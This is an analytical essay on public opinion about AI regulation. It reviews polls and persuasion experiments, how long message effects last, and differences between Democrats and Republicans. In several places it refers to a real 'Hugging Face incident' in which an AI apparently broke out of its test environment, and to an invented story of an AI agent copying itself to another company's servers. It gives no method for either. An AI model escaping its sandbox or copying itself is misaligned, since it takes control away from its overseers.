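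The highest figures came from statements that voters were asked to agree or disagree with. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. The second statement presents the danger as fact before proposing the remedy. Only 7% disagreed with it, so even before July there were few open opponents whose minds the Hugging Face incident could change.

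The table repeats the earlier calculation for each of these policies, assuming that a message persuades one in ten of the people who don't yet support the policy.

| Policy | Support now | Rise | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban, when the alternative is standards | 21% | 7.9 points | 470 |
| More regulation (Navigator Research) | 66% | 3.4 points | 3,000 |
| Standards, when the alternative is no regulation | 78% | 2.2 points | 5,400 |
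| An off switch | 86% | 1.4 points | 9,200 |

To test whether a concrete example changes policy views, researchers should therefore ask about policies that divide people. If they ask only about an off switch, they will probably find no effect, even if the example does change people's views on other policies.

### When people hear the other side

Support in a poll might collapse once opponents start to campaign. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey that comes closer to testing this than an ordinary poll does. In July and August 2025, 1,202 adults read briefings on five proposals, weighed arguments for and against them, and then gave their final opinions. Experts from both sides had checked that the material was accurate and the arguments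 were the strongest available.

| Proposal | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests before AI can make decisions about people's lives | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such AI once it is in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained it, if the government asks | 72% | 74% |
| No deepfakes in political advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% |

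Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulating AI that makes such decisions convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. If 69% found an opposing argument convincing and 79% wanted government tests, at least 48% must have done both. As in the message tests, people often found an argument convincing without adopting its position.

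The Maryland survey is more encouraging for supporters of regulation than the AI Impacts polls, in which counterarguments seemed to lower people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. But everyone in the Maryland survey read both sides, so without a control group that read no arguments, the survey can't measure how far the opposing arguments reduced support. Outside a survey, opponents of regulation also don't have to give the other side equal space.

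The survey didn't ask about superintelligence or loss of control in general. The closest question was about a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control, and 74% favored it, down from 81% in 2024. Someone who wants labels on deepfakes may have no view about limits on training advanced models.

Competition with China is another common objection to regulation. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when told that the United States might lose its lead.

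### Perceived risk and the rules people choose

A study by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, links perceived risk to the kind of regulation people want. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries took part in a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

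People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features. The gap was larger among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity.

Lundgren and Tallberg write that perceptions of risk "shape" these preferences, a stronger claim than their design supports. They randomized the features of the proposals, so the 12-point gap is a causal effect of those features on people's choices. But they measured how risky people thought AI was with a question at the start of the survey, rather than randomizing it. People who see AI as risky may be more cautious in general, or trust companies less, and either trait could make them prefer safety. In that case, a message that made someone see AI as riskier might leave their choice of rules unchanged.

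*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that interest in AI and searching for information about it were associated with awareness of European Union rules, but not directly with support for legal requirements. That support was more closely associated with whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. These are correlations too, but they suggest that to increase support for regulation, an example might need to show that current rules failed as well as that an AI misbehaved.

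A conjoint experiment would be a good way to test this. A researcher could tell a random half of respondents about the Hugging Face incident before they choose between proposals. Ceiling effects would be much less of a problem, because respondents have to pick one proposal from each pair and currently favor safety only modestly.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey that asked almost 6,200 Americans whether companies should face major fines in five invented situations. Toscano and Stone's organization, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The share in favor of fines was 70% if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 43% if it gave a student incorrect study help. Support seems to depend on how bad the harm is, and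 it was no higher for the rogue AI than for the one that harmed the teenager. But the survey had no group that answered a general question about fines, so it can't show whether the specific cases raised support.

### Agreeing with a rule and voting on it

People can support a rule and still rank it below many other issues. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). But voters could call every issue urgent. When Navigator Research limited people to five issues for the president and Congress, 21% included AI in October, compared with 61% for inflation and 41% for health care.

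AI has risen on that list from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Most of the increase came after August, when the break-in was already public. As with the Reuters/Ipsos results, that timing fits the September warnings or the election campaign better than an immediate reaction to the break-in.

Two findings from the November midterm elections look contradictory but can both be right. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan says AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in exit polls. A voter can call data centers a major factor and still name the cost of living as the main reason for their vote, and someone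 worried about electricity bills may not think of a data center as an AI issue.

Voters did act when the policy itself was on the ballot. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centers. These results can't be applied to the whole country, because such measures tend to appear where residents have already organized. They also concern buildings rather than the behavior of AI systems. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills' panel that voters weren't angry about any specific thing happening with AI but felt that the world was slipping out of their control. This is one adviser's impression, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that a single incident drives votes.

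Toscano and Stone tried to measure directly how a candidate's position on AI affects vote choice. They randomly varied the candidate's party and position, then asked people whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Making AI companies liable for harm to children was popular with supporters of both parties. Toscano and Stone call the results "genuine causal estimates" but also advise readers to take such answers with a grain of salt. The caution is better justified than the claim. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the positions, but people were still reporting how their own views had changed, which Graham and Coppock found they do badly. Asking people to choose between two candidates would have avoided this problem.

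### From agreement to action

Messages that change opinions may not be the ones that make people act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

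The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations slightly, by £0.08 per person in the first experiment. In the second experiment, providing information about the issue changed opinions more than the other seven strategies did, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points.

Across versions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These estimates are very imprecise because the experiments had only 15 and 8 versions, respectively. The interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.55, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

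For AI campaigns, the more useful result is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. If the same holds for AI regulation, the 66% who already want more of it leave fewer people to persuade, but they are also a large group who might act if asked. None of the petitions concerned AI, though, and a conversation with a persuasive chatbot is very different from reading a news story.

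More than a quarter of participants in Social Change Lab's trial signed a petition for AI regulation, which shows that researchers can measure action on this subject. No experiment seems to have tested whether a real AI incident makes people donate or write to a legislator. If an example raised the share of existing supporters who write to Congress from 2% to 4%, a survey that asked only for opinions would still find 66% support for regulation and show no effect.

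## How long the effects last

Laws take months or years to pass, so a campaign for AI regulation needs messages whose effects outlast the survey. No experiment on AI risk messages appears to have contacted its participants again to see whether the effects lasted. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* mentions no later survey of the people in Ward's study. Participants in the study by Hou and colleagues took an average of 38 minutes to answer both sets of questions and do the reading in between. The studies by AI Impacts and by Hoes and Gilardi also seem to have surveyed each person only once.

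The published results therefore show what people think shortly after reading, and the comparison between examples and statistics could change later. If people remember cases better than numbers, as exemplification theory holds, the tiny advantage of Ward's victim stories might have grown as readers forgot the statistics, but it might also have disappeared by the next day.

### Op-eds, advertisements and conversations

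Researchers have done such follow-ups on other subjects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned online workers to read one of five real op-eds or nothing. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat tax, and took two to four minutes to read. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* reports that the study had 3,571 participants and that, immediately afterwards, the op-eds had moved readers toward the author's position by an average of 0.52 standard deviations.

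Coppock and colleagues asked the questions again after 10 and 30 days without showing anyone the op-eds again. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it declined little more by day 30. By then 31% of participants had dropped out, but people who had read an op-ed were about as likely to return as people who hadn't.

The effects of television advertising faded much faster in a field experiment in Texas. In January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's reelection campaign let researchers randomly choose when its advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how often they would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) telephoned about 1,000 voters a day to track opinion for *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks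 when the advertisements aired, but the effect on the following week's opinion was −0.17 points. Texas may be an extreme case, because advertising effects seem to fade more slowly in presidential elections than in state ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Participants discussed a political issue with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the original 4,055 participants gave their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

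| Message | Time until follow-up | Initial effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op-eds (Coppock and colleagues) | 10 days | 0.52 standard deviations | about 50% |
| The same op-eds | 30 days | the same | about 50% |
| Television advertisements (Gerber and colleagues) | the following week | 4.73 points | none |
| AI conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months, median 10 | 12.9 points | 14% |
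| Conversations with human persuaders (same study) | the same | 7.3 points | 5% |

Two earlier tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o model measured different things and got different results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured people's views on particular political issues and reported that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. OpenAI's own tests, described in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), measured which party people preferred, and the effect was close to zero after only a week.

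The Texas advertisements also concerned a vote choice, and their effect disappeared just as quickly. People may return to their usual party or candidate faster than to an old opinion on a policy. If so, the op-eds and the conversations about issues are better guides than the advertisements to how long effects on views of AI risk last. This pattern comes from only a handful of studies, which also differed in length and format.

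Follow-ups are also useful for ruling out demand effects, which are unlikely to last ten months.

### Half-lives

If an effect loses the same proportion of its remaining size every day, it has a half-life, the time it takes to shrink by half:

- Effect after time t: E(t) = E₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)
- Half-life: h = t ÷ log₂(E₀/E(t))

Here E₀ is the immediate effect and h is the half-life. The op-eds lost half of their effect in 10 days, so h would be 10 days. At that rate, an eighth of the effect would have remained after 30 days, but about half did. A single half-life therefore doesn't describe how the op-eds' effect faded.

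The other studies also imply longer half-lives when the follow-up is later. The conversations that kept 36% to 42% of their effect after a month imply a half-life of 20 to 24 days, while the AI conversations with a ten-month follow-up imply one of about 3.6 months. If the half-life were constant, it would not depend on when researchers measured it. Some of the variation must come from differences between the messages, but we would also expect this pattern if part of every effect fades within days and the rest fades slowly.

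Coppock and colleagues suggest that the two parts might be priming, which brings certain considerations to the front of someone's mind, and information, which people keep after the priming has worn off. Gerber and colleagues also attribute the brief effect of the Texas advertisements to priming. That fits the advertisements' content, since the main television one showed sweeping landscapes while Perry said how proud he was of Texas.

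In an invented experiment, a story about an AI agent that copied itself to another company's servers raises support for a licensing law by 6 percentage points. After a week, the effect is 3 points. Two quite different accounts fit these numbers:

| | Immediately | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole effect has a half-life of 7 days | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 points have a half-life of 3.5 days and 2 points last | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

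A researcher who stops measuring after a week can't tell whether, after a month, the story will have almost no effect or a third of its original effect. The ten-month results suggest that this remaining effect may eventually fade too, but a 2-point effect that lasts several months could still matter to a campaign.

An action, such as signing a petition, can outlast the enthusiasm that prompted it. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuaded people to give an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group gave. When the researchers offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could detect no effect, but the charity still had the money from the first donation. A campaign with a striking example should therefore ask for signatures straight away.

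### Why a real incident might last longer

According to the information account, news of a real incident is more likely to have a lasting effect, because people can learn something new from it about what AI systems do. Someone could stop feeling alarmed within days and still remember that an AI once escaped from a test.

However, the messages with lasting effects contained far more information than a typical incident story. The op-eds were full-length articles, and the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' debates made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A short account of a break-in gives readers one memorable fact and a good deal of alarm. If most of its immediate effect comes from the alarm, the effect may fade more like that of the Texas advertisements.

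Later coverage could make up for this, as when the Hugging Face incident returned to the news in September. A company's internal investigation or a similar break-in elsewhere can remind people of the first case without any effort by campaigners. An abstract argument has no follow-up news of this kind, although a new incident could remind people of it too.

Repeated coverage could also weaken people's reactions. The tenth report of an AI escaping its test environment may seem like a routine software problem, especially if the first nine incidents led to no serious harm. Pew's polling has been flat since 2023, which is consistent with this explanation but also with such news never having affected people much.

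To illustrate both possibilities, suppose a story like the invented one appears every week and each story's effect has a half-life of a week. In the first row, each new story adds 6 points. In the second, people get used to the news, so each story adds half as much as the one before.

| Effect just after each story | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond equally every time | 6.0 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 11.3 |
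| People get used to the news | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the effect levels off near 12 points because each week's loss cancels out the next story's gain. If the coverage then stopped, less than 1 point would remain four weeks later. In the second row, the effect shrinks even though the coverage continues. An experiment in which everyone reads a single story can't show which row is closer to the truth.

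### Experiments with repeated exposure

The Texas experiment did repeat its message, running advertisements for up to three weeks. According to J-PAL, the heaviest schedule improved Perry's standing by 6 points. But the effect disappeared within a week after the advertisements stopped.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied longer exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

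Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Repeating a message may still work. The chatbot could argue its case only when the topic came up, and few people talk to a chatbot about economic policy every day, so some participants may have encountered very little persuasion. The open conversation also came last, after arguments from the early weeks had had time to fade. With a half-life of 10 days, an argument from the first day would retain only 2% of its effect after eight weeks. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to give one group the same open argument every week and another group only once.

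The experiment is more informative about reach than about how long effects last. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much AI persuasion threatens democracies, because people outside a survey can leave an openly persuasive conversation. People can also stop reading an article about an AI incident. A survey experiment estimates the effect on people who read the story, and most of the public may never read it.

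Repeated exposure might affect people's general impression of AI more than their view of one policy. Hou and colleagues leave open whether describing AI in human terms has an effect when exposure is gradual and continued. Small effects from single articles on AI risk could also add up, but no experiment appears to have tested this.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs, with effects lasting up to 21 days. The AI did not strengthen anyone's existing views, even when that was its task. If stories about AI incidents work similarly, repeating them to people who already worry about AI may achieve little.

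### A follow-up survey for AI examples

A good test would compare people who read a concrete example, people who read an abstract argument about the same danger, and a control group, as earlier sections proposed. Researchers would ask participants how concerned they are about AI and whether they support a policy that divides people. They would ask before the reading, immediately after it, and a month later. The last survey should look unrelated to the first and mix the AI questions with questions on other subjects, so that participants don't try to repeat their earlier answers.

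An effect that has faded takes many more participants to detect. If 60% of the control group supports the policy and the example raises that by 6 points, a study with about 1,000 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 2 points remain after a month, the study needs about 9,300 people in each group for the same chance. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the op-ed study, it would have to start with 13,500 in each group.

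Jordan and colleagues found that asking people's views beforehand cut standard errors roughly in half, which would reduce the number of participants needed at the start to about 3,400 per group. The reduction would probably be smaller over a month, because people's opinions also change for unrelated reasons.

Comparing two messages is even harder. If half of the 0.06-point advantage of Ward's victim stories remained after a month, a study as precise as hers would need nearly 10,000 people to complete the follow-up to detect the difference.

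The gap between the groups will also narrow, even if nobody's concern has faded, if the control group hears about the incident in the news during the month. The researchers could ask at the end whether participants had heard about the case elsewhere, but they shouldn't simply exclude everyone who had, because people who read the story in the experiment are more likely to notice later coverage. Using a real but little-known incident would be safer.

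The same study could test reminders by sending a random half of each group a two-sentence update on the incident after three weeks. If concern rose by the same amount in every group, the update would only be having its own effect as news. A larger rise among people who had read the original story would be evidence that later coverage can revive the effect of an earlier example.

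## How Democrats and Republicans respond

Campaigns for AI laws usually need support from both parties, so they want to know whether a story that alarms Democrats also alarms Republicans. Polls mostly measure which party is already more worried, not how a story changes each party's concern. Suppose an invented story about an escaped AI raises Democrats' average concern from 5.0 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and Republicans' from 4.2 to 4.5. Democrats are more worried before and after, but the story raises concern by 0.3 points in both parties.

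### Which party is more worried

In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. If about 500 people from each party answered, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is roughly 18 to 30 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Most other polls have found smaller gaps. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report almost none in Pew's June 2025 data, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost none in July 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in the same week as YouGov's, found a 7-point gap on whether safety or innovation matters more.

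| Poll | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop (Pew) | June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 61% | 52% | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Negative impact on the US | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| The same poll | the same | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
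| University of Wisconsin–Madison | July 2026 | At least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16, 2026 | Safety is the higher priority | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | More anxious than hopeful | 46% | 34% | 12 |

Different cutoffs may explain part of the difference between the party gaps in the YouGov and Wisconsin polls, but not all of it. YouGov's figure counts only people who chose "very serious", while the Wisconsin figure counts everyone who saw at least some risk. Nearly everyone meets that lower cutoff, which leaves less room for a gap. But if worry followed a bell curve of the same width in each party, YouGov's figures would put the two averages 0.63 standard deviations apart. A cutoff that included 85% of Democrats would then include only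 about 66% of Republicans, a gap of 19 points instead of the 1 point in the Wisconsin poll. Counting only the strongest answer doesn't widen the gap in the Annenberg poll either, where 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expected a very negative impact.

The size of the partisan gap seems to depend more on the subject of the question. Annenberg found a 21-point gap on whether AI will harm the environment (58% and 37%) but only a 9-point gap on privacy (74% and 65%). Its 22-point gap on regulation may partly reflect opinions of the Trump administration, because people who say the government has done too little are criticizing whoever is in charge. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. When the AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory standards, a question that didn't require people to judge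 the government's record, the gap was 5 points.

Two questions about the same policy can divide the parties differently. In the AI Policy Institute's June report, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review process for new models. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports 76% and 64% support on another of the institute's questions about formal review. The article's overall figure of 68% matches a June survey question that offered a "light touch" as the alternative. If that is the question, offering the alternative may have widened the gap between the parties, though part of the difference could be chance.

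The dates of the polls could matter too. YouGov's poll came after the Hugging Face incident and during the September warnings, while most of the polls with small gaps came earlier. But *Trump and AI* is also from September, and Navigator's October gap is half the size of YouGov's. To find out whether the gap grew, YouGov would need party breakdowns for the same question from before July.

Some of the small gaps between the parties are also less certain than they look. The AI Policy Institute surveyed about 339 Republicans. If it surveyed a similar number of Democrats, the interval around its 9-point gap in concern runs from about −1 to 19 points after allowing for weighting.

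Statistical controls can also hide a gap between the parties. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 poll in which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favored strict regulation. It reports that party had no significant effect after controlling for ideology, age and other traits. But ideology is much of what separates the parties, so a campaign addressing Republicans still faces the 12-point gap.

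*What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M., Clearer Thinking) reports that political views didn't predict overall concern. This finding has a similar weakness, because the model included three overlapping measures of how conservative people were, which makes it hard to detect the effect of any one of them. More conservative participants worried slightly less about inequality (r = −0.22) and discrimination (r = −0.16). The article leaves out correlations weaker than 0.15, so there may have been small differences on other issues, but a gap as large as the one YouGov found would probably have shown up.

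Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about it. By June 2025, concern had fallen to 50% among Republicans and risen to 51% among Democrats. This shift would be hard to explain if worry about AI came mainly from fixed differences between liberals and conservatives. It fits better with the idea that people trust a technology more when their own party is in power, although other things also changed over those two years.

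### Company leaders' warnings and the real incident

Engagious's focus groups provide the most suggestive evidence that the parties respond differently. The executives' warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, while the Hugging Face story that replaced them convinced both.

The bigger change among conservatives would be useful to campaigners if it held up. Conservatives may distrust these executives, or experts in general, and believing a message about a real incident doesn't require trusting either. But liberals already found the first version fairly convincing, so there was less room to persuade them further. The change would have looked bigger among conservatives even if the incident was equally persuasive to everyone.

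The groups were also too small for this comparison. Each round had 20 conservatives and 20 liberals. With groups that size, even a randomized test would have needed a difference of at least 1.25 standard deviations between the two sides' responses to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference that large would be enormous for this field.

Conservatives and liberals also differed on regulation. Conservatives accepted it "grudgingly" and preferred specific rules to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce rules competently or that companies would obey them. Conservatives worried more about China, and some of the men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A script that convinces both sides of the danger may still need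 different arguments for each about what to do.

### Why most experiments can't compare the parties

To test whether a message affects Democrats and Republicans differently, researchers estimate its effect in each party and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses only part of the sample, and both contain sampling error.

Suppose N people take part, half Democrats and half Republicans. A random half of each party reads the message. Answers have a standard deviation of σ in every group.

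- Standard error of the overall effect, with N/2 people in each group: √(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N
- Standard error of the effect in one party, with N/4 people in each group: √(4σ²/N + 4σ²/N) = 2√2σ/√N
- Standard error of the difference between the parties' effects: √2 × 2√2σ/√N = 4σ/√N

The difference between the parties has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If the difference is also half as large as the overall effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the overall effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the difference as reliably as the overall effect.

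In the invented experiment from the first section, the story raised concern among 1,000 participants by 0.30 points, with a standard error of 0.095. Suppose the true effects are 0.375 points among Democrats and 0.225 among Republicans. The true difference is 0.15 points, but the estimate of it would have a standard error of 0.19, so the researchers would detect the difference only about one time in eight. The table shows how many people they would need to measure gaps of different sizes as reliably as they measured the overall effect.

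| Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4,000 |
| 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 16,000 |

An ordinary study could therefore detect a message that works only on Democrats, but would usually miss one that works only somewhat better on them than on Republicans. If asking people's views beforehand halves the standard errors, as Jordan and colleagues found, the study would need 4,000 people instead of 16,000. Including independents, or having many more Democrats than Republicans in the sample, would raise that number.

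The experiments on AI messages are far too small to show whether Democrats and Republicans respond differently. Clearer Thinking compared 200 people with 203, so even if the parties had been equally represented, only about 100 people from each would have read each version. Roniger's study, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, split 1,200 people among four groups, and Brodeur and colleagues split 2,142 among five. Ward's 1,794 participants lived in three countries with different parties. Victim stories had an advantage of only about 0.06 points in that study, so a party difference half that size would be 0.03 points.

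When a study like these reports that party made no difference, the confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a message works better on Democrats because its effect was significant for them but not for Republicans. In the example above, the effect would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero for Democrats and 1.7 for Republicans, so this pattern could easily appear without good evidence of a difference between the parties.

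### Experiments that report ideology

The largest relevant experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), is about jobs. In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy took part. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

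Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology. But the p-value for the 2.6-point effect implies a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference in effect between equal left and right halves of the sample would have a standard error of about 2.4. To have an 80% chance of being detected, that difference would need to be about 6.8 points, as large as the whole effect of the pessimistic statement. Even with more than 11,000 people, the study could easily have missed the difference between an effect of 8 points on the left and 5 on the right.

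People's existing views of AI seemed to matter more. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. If the same is true of stories about AI incidents, the less worried party could respond more strongly, provided its members aren't also more skeptical of the story. The effects on policy views had disappeared when 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later.

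*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment on campaigns that use AI to contact voters. On some questions, left-leaning Americans reacted more strongly to the use of AI. Ideology mainly changed the size of the reaction, not its direction. The experiment concerned a campaign's choice to use AI, not an AI system that misbehaves, so it is weak evidence about how liberals would respond to the Hugging Face incident.

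Lundgren and Tallberg found modest differences between left and right, though they had expected left-leaning people to prefer rules from governments over rules from companies. Their experiment tested features of regulation in seven countries, so it provides little evidence about how Democrats and Republicans respond to a frightening example.

### Attaching a party to a rule

Voters often learn about a policy and its sponsor at the same time. Information about which party or politician supports a policy, called a party cue, can change people's opinion of the policy even if the policy stays the same. Ma and Miles (2025) tested this with an invented trade agreement. Support fell when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it.

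No experiment appears to have randomly credited the same AI safety rule to Trump for some people and to Democrats for others. In the closest experiment, Toscano and Stone varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Supporting a block on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in strongly Republican states but not elsewhere.

That result needs confirmation, because Toscano and Stone divided the country into three groups of states after noticing a difference in their data. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states make 36 combinations, with an average of about 170 people in each. Some large differences will appear by chance among that many small groups.

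Demand Progress (2025) asked about a bill to block state AI laws, first without naming a sponsor. Among Democrats, 57% apparently opposed it. The pollster then told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, and about 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. The increase may be due to the mention of Trump and Republicans, but the second question was about what leaders should do, not what respondents themselves thought, and everyone had already answered the first question.

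*Trump and AI* suggests that Trump's name could matter. Republicans and Democrats differ by 36 points in approval of Trump's handling of AI policy (40% and 4%), compared with 7 points on putting safety first. These are different questions, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of mentioning Trump. 42% of Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy, while almost none were unsure about his performance as president. Many Republicans therefore still seem to have no party line on AI to follow, and a clear position from Trump could influence them.

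Two other designs would help. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) reports a survey experiment that varied both the content of messages about AI and who delivered them. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) compares deceptive uses of AI by either party, using separate samples of 1,489 Democrats and 1,485 Republicans. Recruiting by party avoids lopsided samples, but sample size remains a problem. With about 495 people per group, such a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the parties' responses only if that difference is at least 0.25 standard deviations.

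A researcher could combine these designs with a real incident. Half of the participants from each party would read about the Hugging Face break-in, and then all participants would judge the same testing requirement, credited at random to Trump, to Democrats in Congress or to nobody. This would show whether an example still raises support for a rule when the other party proposes it.

### Whether AI will become a party issue

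Politicians have already begun to divide over AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* finds that Democrats in Congress mostly want more guardrails and Republicans mostly favor a hands-off approach. *How new issues become polarized* says legislators agreed earlier partly because AI was so new that the parties had not yet sent clear cues. If that is right, voters could also come to agree less as they learn where their leaders stand.

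Some public views of AI have become more partisan. Republicans and Democrats rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats have since become much less favorable and Republicans more so. Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's economic effects correlated with political preferences. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that by September 2026 Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue, which gives them a reason to campaign on it.

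Competition with China is likely to divide Democrats and Republicans. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Two people can therefore find the Hugging Face incident equally frightening but disagree about whether the United States should slow down or make sure China doesn't build such systems first.

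Some safety policies appeal more to Republicans than to Democrats. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls, and 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing of advanced models. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of large technology companies crosses party lines. In October, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation.

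Battiston and colleagues found that political statements about AI reduced polarization, which they measured by how many people chose an optimistic or pessimistic petition over a balanced one. But the politician in the statements was fictitious and had no party. People might react differently to a speech by Trump or by a Democratic leader attacking him.

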